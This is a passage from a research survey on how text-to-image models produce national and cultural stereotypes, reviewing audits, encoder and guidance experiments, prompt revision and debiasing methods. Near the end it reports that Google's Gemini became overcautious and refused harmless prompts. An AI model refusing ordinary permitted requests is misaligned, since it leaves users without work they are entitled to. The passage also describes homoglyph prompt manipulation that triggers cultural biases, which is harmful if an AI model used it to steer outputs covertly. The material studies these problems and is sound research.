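*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* summarizes two later audits by Birhane's group on the effects of enlarging the collection. The first scored samples of the captions for hateful language and found more of it in the two-billion-pair English collection than in LAION-400M. The second tested 14 CLIP-type models on photographs from the Chicago Face Database. Training on the larger collection raised the probability of labelling Black men as criminals by 65% and Latino men by 69% for some large models, but lowered it for some smaller ones. More data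 therefore doesn't reliably weaken a stereotype. These findings are relevant to Stable Diffusion from version 2 onwards, which uses text encoders trained on LAION data, but the audits concern race, and neither compares the data with generated images.

Christoph Schuhmann, a co-founder of LAION, warned in the release announcement for the first collection, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (2021), that it was "non-curated" and not meant for any real-world product. Schuhmann and colleagues addressed bias more fully in the datasheet included in their 2022 paper. They attributed the biases to the source, since data from the internet "mirrors the broader biases of society", and credited Birhane and colleagues with opening the discussion. They also warned that models trained on the collection could reinforce stereotypes about marginalized communities.

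The mirror comparison is an incomplete explanation. The collection reflects the alt-text on English-language websites and the effects of CLIP filtering, rather than the world or even the web as a whole. South America, for example, provides 1.6% of the places named in its English captions. The datasheet itself acknowledges the effect of filtering.

The team also wrote that "under no circumstance" should anyone put models into production using the uncurated data. Stability AI, which the datasheet lists as one of the project's two sponsors, released Stable Diffusion to the public in the same year. Its developers trained it partly on filtered subsets, but they filtered for resolution and visual appeal, not for how the images portray a country.

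### The closest direct comparison

Researchers would have to compare generated images of, for example, Ethiopian men with the training images of Ethiopian men to determine how much the model adds. No published study appears to have done this for people by nationality. Basu and colleagues came closest, but they studied objects and places. They used Stable Diffusion 1.3, which was trained on the English part of LAION-5B, and generated 250 images for each combination of subject and country with prompts like "photo of a car in India". They compared these with training images for the same subject and country whose captions had at most ten tokens.

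They measured variety with the Vendi score:

diversity = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the images in a set, after each entry is divided by the number of images. Like exp(H) in GeoDiv, the result can be read as an effective number of different images, so a set of identical images scores 1. On average, the training images were 2.7 times as diverse as the generated ones.

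A second test measured precision, the share of generated images that lie close to some real image in CLIP-type vector space, and recall, the share of real images that lie close to some generated one. Precision was moderate to high, while recall was near zero for every continent. This means that most generated images resembled something in the training data but left out nearly all of its variety.

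The narrowing affected rich and poor countries alike, so it can't by itself explain why one country's generated cars look broken. In the paper's example, the generated cars for India looked old and dilapidated, although the training images showed a wide range of cars. The contrast between generated and training images was much weaker for the United States. If counts confirmed this impression, it would be amplification in the full sense, because the model was trained on images of many kinds of Indian cars but generated the most run-down ones.

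The gap in variety between the generated images and the web photographs is probably smaller than measured. Basu and colleagues point out that even short captions contain details that the prompts lack, and the generated images were often close-ups of an object that the web photographs showed in many contexts. Variety is also a poor guide to quality. The generated kitchens for Morocco scored 2.52 for variety and those for the United States 1.67, although the researchers had found only 144 Moroccan kitchens in the data and 30,818 American ones. Some of the variety in the Moroccan images came from scenes that were outdoors or didn't show a kitchen.

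Basu and colleagues classed a car as Indian if its caption named any place in India. This included the rental car in Vadodara, whose caption doesn't resemble the prompt "photo of a car in India". Their baseline is therefore closer to the keyword search that made Stable Diffusion look so biased about engineers than to the matched captions that removed most of the effect. This makes the lack of variety in the generated Indian cars, compared with the training images, weaker evidence against the caption hypothesis than it seems.

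The missing step is to compare how often cars are dilapidated in three sets of images: training images of Indian cars with "India" or "Indian" in the caption, training images of Indian cars with only a city named in the caption, and the generated images. If dilapidated cars were as common in the "India" or "Indian" group as in the generated images, the captions would explain the stereotype. If they were only as common as in the city-only group, the cause would have to lie in the text encoder, the denoising network or the guidance setting.

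## Experiments that isolate each stage of image generation

In Stable Diffusion, researchers can change the text encoder, the denoising network or the sampling settings while keeping the others fixed. The experiments on foreign letters, prompt language and prompt revision concern nationality or culture. Most of the others concern gender, and a few concern race. These experiments show how a component can affect an image, but not how much it contributes to the Ethiopian car appearing broken.

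### One foreign letter

The Latin letter o and the Greek omicron look the same on screen, but a computer stores them as different characters. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, put such look-alikes into English prompts. In DALL-E 2, they replaced the o of "of" in "A photo of an actress" with a look-alike from the Korean, Arabic or Indian Oriya script. A human reader would hardly notice the swap, but the women's faces, clothes and jewellery changed to match the script.

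With version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, they could also keep the seed fixed, so that the letter was the only difference between two images. They wrote 30 prompts about people, buildings and other subjects such as food and clothing, and generated ten images per prompt with the letter and ten without it. A CLIP model then scored how well each image matched a version of the prompt that named the culture, such as "A small Greek town". They measured the letter's effect as the average relative increase in that score:

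Relative Bias = average of (S_with − S_without) / S_without

The Greek letter mainly changed images of buildings, the Korean and African letters strongly affected images of people, and the Arabic letter changed images of all three kinds of subject. The letter ọ, which is used in Vietnamese and several African languages, made DALL-E 2's images look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African.

To find out where this happens, the researchers subtracted the text encoder's vector for a Latin letter from its vector for a Korean one and added the difference to the vector for an English prompt. The images took on Korean features, although the text was unchanged. The researchers also found that CLIP's vectors for letters from five scripts were closer than its vectors for Latin letters to those for words about the matching cultures, with effect sizes of 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations. A version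 of CLIP trained on a hundred languages had no significant associations of this kind.

Finally, they retrained only the encoder to treat five of the look-alikes as a plain o. This removed nearly all of the effect and hardly changed a standard measure of image quality (from 17.05 to 17.22, where lower is better).

This last test gives limited evidence about the encoder's role. If the encoder produces the same vectors for two prompts, the same seed has to produce the same picture, whatever the denoising network has learned. Retraining the encoder to ignore the word "Ethiopian" would also remove the broken cars, but that wouldn't show that the encoder had caused them. The encoder determines whether a cultural cue reaches the denoising network, which still has to supply the Korean clothes. Struppek and colleagues themselves say that the interaction of the two components is crucial.

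The experiment shows that a single character can trigger a cultural association. The letter omicron doesn't mean "Greek", but it probably appears in training captions alongside pictures of Greece, which seems to be enough to create the association.

### Switching off the cultural signal

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Where Culture Fades*, looked for the part of the text encoder that carries cultural cues. Using two multilingual image models, AltDiffusion and PEA-Diffusion, they compared prompts with a cultural word ("an Italian architecture") to prompts with only the noun. In each encoder, they looked for the layer where the cultural word most influenced the noun. Within that layer, they identified a small set of units that responded to cultural words.

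They then switched those units off in PEA-Diffusion. Two vision-language models classified each image as representing one of 15 languages or regions, or as unclear. Their classifications were correct for 35.62% of the normal images but only 7.65% of the images made without the units, which is about chance level. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen units reduced accuracy only to 33.04%.

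This is good evidence that a few units in the encoder carry most of the cultural signal, at least in PEA-Diffusion, but it doesn't show whether that signal is a stereotype. An image scores well on the test if a model can recognize its culture, and adding a stereotypical detail, such as a pyramid for Egypt, is a reliable way to make the culture recognizable.

### Skewed text vectors

The encoder can also skew images when the prompt names no group. Wu and colleagues compared "person", "woman" and "man" in otherwise identical prompts and tracked the differences through each stage. In version 1.4, the text vectors for "person" were closer to those for "man" (similarity 0.931) than to those for "woman" (0.909). The same was true of the grids at the end of denoising (0.798 against 0.770) and of the finished images. Version 2.0 has a different encoder but produced the same order at every stage.

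Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding, the encoder's numerical version of the prompt. The order in which the skew appears fits this conclusion, but they didn't alter the embeddings, so the denoising network could still have added a skew of its own.

*LightFair* (2025) measured bias in the text vectors and images for six occupations, using CLIP's shared space for texts and images both times. It concluded that the encoder introduces the bias and the denoising network amplifies it. Wu and colleagues' results don't show the same amplification. In version 1.4's text vectors, "man" was 24% closer to "person" than "woman" was (a distance of 0.069 against 0.091), but after denoising it was only 12% closer (0.202 against 0.230). By this rough measure the skew shrank, although distances between text vectors may not be comparable with those between denoised grids.

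Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, went further and trained a small image model from scratch. They first proved a limit on how different the images for two prompts can be:

difference ≤ √T × L × |e(nurse) − e(woman nurse)|

The difference is 0 if the two prompts produce the same range of images and 1 if the ranges don't overlap. T is the length of the denoising process, L is the most the network's output can change per unit of change in the text vector, and the last term is the distance between the two text vectors. If "nurse" lies close enough to "woman nurse", the model has to draw mostly women for "nurse". By the same reasoning, a model whose encoder places "a house" very close to "an American house" will draw American houses by default. This could help explain the American default, but it doesn't explain why the model draws an African house as a hut. The researchers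 also acknowledge that the limit only constrains the images when the vectors are extremely close.

The experiment trained the model on 36,000 images, with 6,000 each of male and female nurses, philosophers and people in general. Although the images were balanced by gender, the word vector for "nurse" was closer to "woman" (0.441) than to "man" (0.255), and the one for "philosopher" was closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176). In the images the model generated after training, women made up 59.6% of the nurses, 44.6% of the philosophers and 50.4% of the people in general.

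This is the only experiment here that rules out unbalanced training images as the cause, but it is small. Only 109 images of nurses and 130 of philosophers were clear enough to classify. On its own, the figure for philosophers could easily be due to chance, although the gap between the two occupations probably isn't. The images measured 64 by 64 pixels, and the word vectors came from an older system than CLIP. Skewed vectors moved the balance by ten points at most, while audits of nationality prompts have found features such as sombreros in nearly every image.

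### The language of the prompt

The language of a prompt, such as Finnish, gives the encoder a cue even when the prompt is about someone from another country. To measure this, Holtermann and colleagues named each of 171 nationalities and similar groups in short prompts about a person, a woman or a man. Native speakers translated the prompts into 13 other languages, and the researchers ran them all with the same seed on seven models.

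Their score compares an image's vector, e, with the average image for the group that the prompt names and the average image for the language it is written in:

score = cos(group average, e) − cos(language average, e)

For an image of Ethiopians generated from a Finnish prompt, for example, a negative score means that the image has more in common with other images from Finnish prompts than with other images of Ethiopians. Six of the seven models had negative averages, with SDXL the lowest at −0.048. AltDiffusion, whose developers had trained it on several languages, averaged 0.05. When three people judged which culture an image showed, their majority choice agreed with the score 74% of the time.

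Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68% of the images from prompts written in Finnish. Only one of the 171 groups was Finnish, so nearly all of these prompts asked for someone from elsewhere. A vision-language model used words like "arid", "sandy" or "bush" to describe features in more than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's images from prompts in Amharic, the main language of government in Ethiopia. The language of a prompt can therefore affect the landscape much as a nationality word does. Scores for prompts about houses, tested in seven languages, were similar to the scores for people (a correlation of 0.876).

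The language of a prompt can change an image without producing a national stereotype. For prompts in Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and several other languages, the model Kandinsky 3 often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes, apparently because it had learned too little of these languages.

The researchers also tested the encoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 layer by layer. They took intermediate text vectors from every fourth layer, passed them to the same denoising network and scored the resulting images. The effect of the language was slight in the early layers, except for Amharic, and grew in the later ones. Since the denoising network stayed the same, the change must come from the encoder. However, vectors from early layers often produce little more than abstract noise, which can't resemble a particular place. Some of the apparent growth may therefore only reflect the images becoming recognizable.

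Shi and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their prompts in other languages often produced culturally neutral or English-looking images. This may be because they used AltDiffusion, the one model that mostly followed the meaning of the prompt in Holtermann and colleagues' test. A model that handles Turkish well can process the Turkish for "a traditional building" like the English phrase and draw the same default building. A model that handles Turkish less well may instead draw whatever it associates with Turkish text. Training on more languages could then replace those associations with the English defaults.

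### Inside the denoising network

Much less is known about which parts of the denoising network cause the word "Ethiopian" to produce a dirt road. *FairFlow* (2026) describes a method that could help identify them. The study ran FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3 twice from the same seed, with prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. It then copied a single layer's output from the early steps of the first run into the second. If the second image becomes more like the first, that layer carries information about the group. The same test with "American" and "Ethiopian" could show whether the man and his car change in the same layer.

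*Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) points out that most earlier work of this kind traced things that the prompt mentions, and so missed how a model fills in details the prompt leaves out, such as the condition of a car. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the network's internal values to find the layers that matter most for these details, and tried the method on SDXL and smaller models.

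### What guidance can do to a minority feature

Guidance, which multiplies the difference that the prompt makes at each step, affects every image whatever its subject. In the ideal case, it draws images x for a prompt c with a probability proportional to

p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w)

Here p(x|c) is how common an image is among those that fit the prompt, p(x) is how common it is among all images, and w is the guidance setting. At w = 1 the p(x) factor disappears, and the model generates each kind of image as often as it occurs among those that fit the prompt.

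As a toy case with invented numbers, suppose that 60% of a country's images and 10% of all images show dirt roads, and that every other image shows a paved road. At w = 2, dirt roads get a weight of 0.6² / 0.1 = 3.6 and paved roads get 0.4² / 0.9 ≈ 0.18. The share of dirt roads is then 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.18), or about 95%. Other starting points give different results:

| Share in the country's images | Share in all images | Share after guidance (w = 2) |
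|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 95% |
| 30% | 10% | 62% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 80% | 36% |

In the second row, most of the country's training images show paved roads, but most of its generated images show dirt roads, because dirt roads are more common in that country's images than in images overall. In the last row, most of the country's training images share a feature, but guidance reduces it to a minority of the generated images because it is still less common there than in images overall. Guidance doesn't change the proportions for a country whose images match the overall average, as in the third row. If web images in general look American, guidance would therefore exaggerate how images of Ethiopia differ from the average and leave images of the United States unchanged. Guidance could also explain why the training images showed a wide range of Indian cars while the generated cars looked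 dilapidated.

The formula can't hold exactly for Stable Diffusion. At the common guidance scale of 7.5, it would make nearly every feature appear in close to 0% or 100% of images, but audits also find shares in between. For example, 27.3% of the Iranians that Stable Diffusion 2 generated wore turbans.

Theoretical work supports the same caution. In *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) showed that two standard sampling methods don't produce this distribution when combined with guidance. In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) proved in a simplified setting that stronger guidance draws more samples from the outer edge of the images that fit the prompt. If guidance is strong enough and the network's predictions contain any error, samples fall outside that range and the images are distorted.

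In the newest analysis, *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe two effects of guidance. It magnifies the features that distinguish each type of image within a category, and it concentrates the results around the single image the model would produce if it started from no noise. They proved that this concentration has a limit, and found both effects in large image models. With nationality words, these effects would make the pictures more extreme as well as more alike, while the toy case covers only how often a feature appears.

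### Changing the settings and nothing else

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, tested guidance on small models whose training data they controlled. In one dataset of handwritten digits, each digit usually appeared on its own background colour. In another, nearly all the faces labelled "young" were women's and nearly all labelled "old" were men's. With the trained model unchanged, weak guidance with few steps could make the images less skewed than the training data, while strong guidance made them more skewed.

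So a single model can reduce or amplify a bias depending on a setting users choose. The result is in the same direction as the toy case, but colours and digits are very different from roads and countries.

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, they varied the number of denoising steps, using the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% and tended to rise with the number of steps, while the share of women fell by about three quarters, from 5.1% to 1.3%. The skew continued to grow after the measured quality of the images stopped improving. They didn't calculate amplification for these images because, as Seshadri and colleagues had shown, the result would depend on which training captions they chose as the baseline.

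The study didn't test nationality words, but it is a reason to compare audits cautiously, because two teams using the same version of Stable Diffusion with different settings could get different results.

### What prompt revision adds

Prompt revision, in which a language model rewrites the user's text, may explain some of the stereotypes in newer products, but it did not cause the huts and broken cars in images from version 1.4. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) examines the rewritten prompts.

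The WORLDVIEW benchmark has 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", in 14 areas of life including housing, work, politics and religion. Each subject appears in one English prompt that names no country and in 31 prompts that each name a country and are written in a language spoken there. For example, the prompt for "a living room in Italy" is in Italian. This makes 8,960 prompts in 15 languages. The researchers sent them to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and collected the revised prompts that the services returned.

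For the prompt "a person doing sports in Egypt", DALL-E 3 added the Nile and the pyramids. For "an opposition politician in Australia", it added the Sydney Opera House and a koala. GPT-Image-1.5 placed "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings with a hint of a Finnish flag.

The first of the study's two scores, markedness, measures how far naming a country moves the revised prompt from the revised prompt without one:

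markedness = 1 − cos(revised prompt without a country, revised prompt with a country)

The United States had the lowest scores (0.21 to 0.31, depending on the system), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland had the highest, up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and countries in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. Language may explain some of this, because the prompts for the United States and the United Kingdom were in English, like the prompts that named no country. But Germany had the third-lowest scores with prompts in German, so language can't be the whole explanation.

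A high score isn't necessarily a fault, since a living room in Egypt should differ from one in Ohio. The second score, flattening, therefore measures whether the additions come from a narrow stock of words that the system uses for every subject:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive to the country. Spread is the share of prompts that contain at least one of the country's ten most distinctive words. If 18% of the vocabulary is distinctive and 90% of the prompts contain one of the ten words, the score is (0.18 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.54.

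Switzerland and Finland scored highest, with Finland reaching 0.55 for Swedish prompts in GPT-Image-1.5. The United States, Germany and Romania scored lowest. For Swiss and Nordic prompts, one of the ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of the revisions, whatever the subject. The places flattened most are rich and European, although the paper's abstract reports flattening of "non-Western and non-Anglophone" places. These cases resemble the Swiss images that local evaluators found stereotyped but not demeaning.

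These were the most distinctive additions for three countries:

| Country | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland (in Finnish) | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Egypt | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya (a long robe) | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary (a rice and lentil dish), palm, feluccas (sailing boats), galabeyas |
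| Mexico | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel picado (cut-paper banners), tacos | papel picado, talavera (painted pottery), mural, tacos, colonial | papel picado, mariachi, colonial, talavera, tacos |

The method selects words that are common for one country and rare for the others, so it would produce a list like this for any country, even if every revision were accurate. Koshary, for example, is an ordinary Egyptian lunch. The stronger evidence is that snow and pine trees appeared in Finnish prompts about advertising and politics. The three systems also differ in places, with "sombrero" among the ten most distinctive Mexican words for DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 but not for GPT-Image-1.5.

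### The same request with and without revision

A pyramid in the revised prompt doesn't prove that revision caused the pyramid in the picture, since the image model might have drawn one anyway. Urman and colleagues therefore took two open models with no revision step, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2, and gave them both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions. They did this for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, all in English, and kept the other settings the same. A vision-language model described the images, and the researchers calculated flattening from the descriptions:

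| Country | SDXL Lightning, original | SDXL Lightning, revised | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| United Kingdom | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 1.29 |
| Australia | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| India | 0.99 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.03 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Some of these scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. In this test, the researchers seem to have added prevalence and spread without halving the sum, so the scores aren't comparable with Finland's 0.55.

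Flattening rose in all eight comparisons. Since only the prompt differed, revising it must have caused the increase, apart from random variation. But the unrevised prompts already produced most of the score. The British images account for about half of the total rise in SDXL Lightning and four-fifths of it in FLUX.2, and four countries are too few for a useful significance test. The original scores don't consist entirely of stereotypes, since American images from unrevised prompts scored about 0.6 even though the researchers found no culturally distinctive terms in them.

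Individual features are easier to interpret. In FLUX.2, the word "jack", as in Union Jack, appeared in the descriptions of 11.7% of British images from the original prompts and 39.8% of those from the revised ones. For Australian images, "desert" rose from 0% to 14.3%. When the image model draws a flag because the revised prompt includes one, the stereotype clearly comes from the language model.

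For India, FLUX.2 added bindis, dhotis (wrapped lower garments) and curry even without revision. Revision added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (coloured floor patterns made for festivals). Markedness in SDXL Lightning's Indian images hardly changed (0.775 before revision and 0.780 after, which is not statistically significant). The word "unpaved" appeared in 6.7% of the descriptions of those images before revision and in none after. Revision can therefore remove a sign of poverty and add a tourist cliché in the same set of images.

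Urman and colleagues write that the stereotypical vocabulary mostly comes from prompt revision. That holds for Britain and Australia in this test, but not for India, where the image models had strong associations of their own. Finland, Egypt and Mexico weren't tested, so we don't know how many of Egypt's pyramids would have appeared without the revised prompt. The revised prompts were also more detailed than the originals, and the researchers didn't test a version that kept the detail but removed the national symbols, so it's unclear how much the symbols matter.

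They did include one country outside the English-speaking world, Switzerland, generating images from prompts in German, French or Italian, the same prompts in English, and GPT-Image-1.5's revisions of the English ones. Revising the English prompts introduced lederhosen and fondue, while changing only the language mostly affected details with no cultural meaning. Changing the language and revising the prompts together altered the images slightly more than revision alone. The researchers didn't remove images in which the model had failed to interpret the German, French or Italian prompt, so some of the apparent effect of language may be due to those failures.

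## Attempts to reduce stereotyped output

Developers can try to reduce stereotypes by retraining the image model, steering it during generation, or changing the prompt. If one of these methods works, that gives some evidence about what causes the stereotypes, because it shows which change was enough to alter the images.

### Retraining on residents' pictures

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) retrained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures that people from China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria had picked to represent their own cultures. For each country, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for five years or more. Each person contributed 20 to 30 captioned images, either their own photographs or ones they found on Google. The pictures cover nine subjects, such as architecture, clothing and food, and include both modern and traditional examples. The dataset,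 called the Cross-Cultural Understanding Benchmark (CCUB), is tiny compared with most image-model datasets, with 134 images for Mexico and 189 for China.

A model that trains on so few pictures tends to copy them. To prevent this, the researchers combined three kinds of error:

loss = 0.7 × L_noise + 0.3 × L_memory + 0.1 × L_contrast

L_noise is the usual error in predicting noise. L_memory measures the difference between the model's predictions for two captions of the same picture, a detailed one written by the contributor and a plainer one written by software. Penalizing this difference keeps the model from learning to reproduce one particular photograph when given the detailed caption.

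L_contrast uses the original model's stereotypes as examples of what to avoid. For each contributed picture, the unmodified model generates five images with the same layout, from the plain caption plus a phrase such as "in Korea". The model in training then generates its own version, and the error is

L_contrast = max(d(new, contributed) − λ × d(new, original model's) + m, 0)

Here d measures how much two images differ in content, λ is a weight and m is a margin. The error reaches zero once the new image is sufficiently closer to the contributed picture than to the original model's image. Because the layouts match, the remaining differences are mostly in things like clothes, materials and the state of the buildings.

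Fifty-one people with experience of living in the five countries then compared four images for each prompt and ranked them from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). These are the average ranks:

| Model | Matches the prompt | Represents the culture | Least stereotyped | Least offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified version 1.4 | 3.09 | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Retrained with L_noise and L_memory | 2.57 | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
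| Also pulled towards contributed pictures | 2.33 | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
| Also pushed away from the original model's images | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

The full method came first on every question, but the preference was far from unanimous. Raters found the simplest retrained version less offensive than the unmodified model in only 63% of comparisons. The rankings also only compare the four images with each other, so the one ranked least stereotyped can still be stereotyped.

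CLIP's score for how well the images matched their prompts fell slightly, from 0.813 to 0.799, although the raters thought the match had improved. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score is unsuitable for judging how well a model depicts a culture. The earlier survey of residents in 27 countries supports this conclusion, since CLIP predicted their preferences barely better than chance.

The researchers retrained only the denoising network and left the text encoder alone. The network learned to draw different buildings from the same encoder vectors for "in Nigeria", so those vectors don't force the model to draw run-down ones. This fits the view that the stereotype comes from the training pictures, though retraining the network could also correct a stereotype that arose elsewhere. The study didn't test retraining on ordinary web photographs of the same countries, so we can't tell how much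 the residents' choices mattered and how much any small set of carefully captioned pictures would have helped.

Training took about two and a half hours per country on a single graphics processor, so recruiting contributors is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Covering the 135 nationalities in ViSAGe, with five contributors each, would require at least 675 people. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could reverse the method to produce the most offensive images possible.

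### Steering towards variety and real photographs

In *Improving Geo-diversity of Generated Images with Contextualized Vendi Score Guidance*, Askari Hemmat, Hall and colleagues (2024) intervened while the model was generating each image, without changing the model itself. Their prompts named an object and a region, such as "car in Africa".

The method uses the Vendi score, the effective number of different images in a set. Two images with a similarity of 0.8, for example, count as about 1.38. The program stores the images it has already made, along with two real photographs of the object. At every fifth denoising step, it adds two terms to the usual guidance:

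direction = usual guidance + α∇VS(x, earlier images) − β∇VS(x, real photographs)

Here x is a rough prediction of the finished image, and ∇VS is the change to x that would raise the Vendi score fastest. The first added term pushes x away from the earlier images. The second has a minus sign, so it pulls x towards the real photographs. Without the second term, the images varied more but sometimes had unrealistic shapes and colours.

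The researchers combined precision (how many generated images resemble real ones) and recall (how much of the real variety they cover) in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These are the results against GeoDE, the collection of photographs that people took in their own regions:

| Method | Average F1 | F1 in the lowest-scoring region |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.364 | 0.322 |
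| Variety only | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| Weaker region word | 0.420 | 0.401 |
| Real photographs only | 0.446 | 0.427 |
| Variety and real photographs | 0.455 | 0.444 |

Without steering, Africa scored lowest because of its low precision, which was 0.273 against an average of 0.413. This means that relatively few of the generated images looked like real photographs from Africa. Its recall, which measures variety, was 0.395, above the average of 0.337. The full method raised Africa's precision to 0.417 and its recall to 0.476.

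The real photographs alone produced about 90% of the gain in average F1. Photographs from random regions worked nearly as well as those from the region in the prompt, so the model evidently didn't have to be trained on what cars in Africa look like. It may already have been able to generate ordinary cars, and the photographs may only have steered it away from its usual depiction of Africa.

Some of the gain may reflect photographic style, because the real photographs came from the same collection the researchers used for scoring. When they increased the weight β, the generated cars sometimes turned to face the camera, as cars in the collection often do. The researchers report that African cars and cooking pots also looked less dilapidated, but they didn't count how many did. In a small study, people in five countries judged which images were closer to real photographs in variety, and they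 chose the steered images 1.44 times as often as the unsteered ones.

The "weaker region word" method subtracts some of the influence of a word like "Africa" during generation. It succeeded, as we would expect if guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures of a region, but the test wasn't designed to isolate that cause.

It helped less when the researchers scored the images against Dollar Street, a collection whose photographers paid special attention to "disadvantaged and isolated areas". The lowest regional F1 score, for Asia, rose only from 0.442 to 0.458. Whether a remedy appears to work therefore depends partly on the reference photographs. The full method raised Asia's score to 0.483 and the average from 0.448 to 0.497. Askari Hemmat and colleagues say that it also reduced disparities between regions, but on Dollar Street the gap between the average and lowest scores grew from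 0.006 to 0.014.

Steering may have to work differently in newer models, where words and image patches influence each other. *FairFlow* tracked the text vectors for neutral occupation prompts in Stable Diffusion 3 and found that they moved towards the vectors for stereotypical versions of the prompts as the image formed. A correction to the prompt alone could therefore weaken during generation. *FairFlow* instead adds a learned correction to the image vectors early in generation, in four layers of FLUX.1-dev and six of Stable Diffusion 3. It reports more balanced gender and race, but its tests didn't cover nationality.

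### Asking for variety in the prompt

Users usually can't retrain or steer a model, but they can name the details it tends to leave out. Earlier requests to Stable Diffusion 1.4 for an African man's mansion had failed, but Basu and colleagues had more success with India in a 2026 test for GeoDiv. Their prompts specified how affluent the scene should be, and they generated the most images for the affluence levels that each model had produced least often. Indian annotators then rated the images.

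The diversity score for affluence rose from 0.56 to 0.94 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 0.62 to 0.87 in version 3 and from 0.52 to 0.88 in FLUX.1. On a five-level scale, a score of 0.56 is equivalent to about 3.2 equally common levels, and 0.94 to about 4.8 (1 + 4 × 0.94). These models could therefore draw a much wider range of Indian scenes than they did by default. However, the test covered only one feature of one country, and someone had to measure the default images before deciding what to add.

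A general request for diversity is easier to write, but its effect is less predictable. *Prompting Away Stereotypes?* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on five occupations, without naming nationalities. It compared plain prompts such as "A CEO in an office" with versions that asked for diversity, using ten images for each combination.

In SDXL Turbo, the plain prompts produced only White CEOs, nurses and teachers. With the diversity instruction, all the nurses were Black, all the teachers were Asian, and no White people appeared in any of the five occupations. These figures leave out people whom the annotators placed in other groups. FLUX.1 changed much less, with its share of White nurses falling from 90% to 83%.

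A likely reason for the overcorrection is that the model generates each image separately. It has no record of the previous nine nurses, so it treats a request for variety across the set as a description of one person. If the model associates "diverse" with Black women, it can draw a Black woman every time. Vendi score guidance avoids this by storing earlier images, and the GeoDiv test avoided it by setting a number of images for each level.

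*BiasIG* compared three remedies on Stable Diffusion 1.5, again without testing nationality. On its measure of how closely the people in the images match real-world statistics, the unmodified model scored 86.6 out of 100. FairDiffusion, which adds instructions about demographic groups, scored 89.2, and a retraining method scored 92.3. PreciseDebias, which uses a language model to add details to the prompt, scored highest at 93.4, halving the original model's gap from a perfect score. But those details are chosen to match real-world shares of gender and ethnicity, which is close to what the benchmark measures.

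The methods rank differently on a second measure, which compares opposite prompts such as "rich" and "poor". The score rises above 50 when a model overrepresents a group in images for one prompt and underrepresents it in images for the other. The unmodified model scored 64.0, PreciseDebias 57.6 and the retraining method 55.9. All three remedies weakened the link between identity and status without removing it.

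Urman and colleagues found that prompt revision can introduce stereotypes, so leaving the wording to a language model also has risks. Askari Hemmat and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Llama 2, Meta's language model, for a prompt template that would make objects more varied, with "no amplification of geographic stereotypes". Its examples included a wooden mask overlooking the savannah in Kenya and a colourful sari draped over bamboo.

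### Google's pause of Gemini's images of people

In February 2024, Google paused image generation in its Gemini app because an attempt to add diversity went wrong. The feature, which used Google's Imagen 2 model, had launched three weeks earlier. According to Gizmodo (2024), users were outraged by images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and by the app's apparent refusal to draw white people. Morris (2024) reported the pause on 22 February in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

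The next day, Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes of the problem in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts or by changing the image model, so we can't tell from this episode which method is riskier.

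The post also says that a request for football players, or for someone walking a dog, should produce a range of people, but a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular cultural or historical context, should produce what the user asked for.

Raghavan's rule works well for the Vikings but is little help with "an Ethiopian man with his car". The man should be Ethiopian, but the rule doesn't specify whether the cars should match those on Ethiopian roads or cover every condition from wrecked to new.

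### What should the images show?

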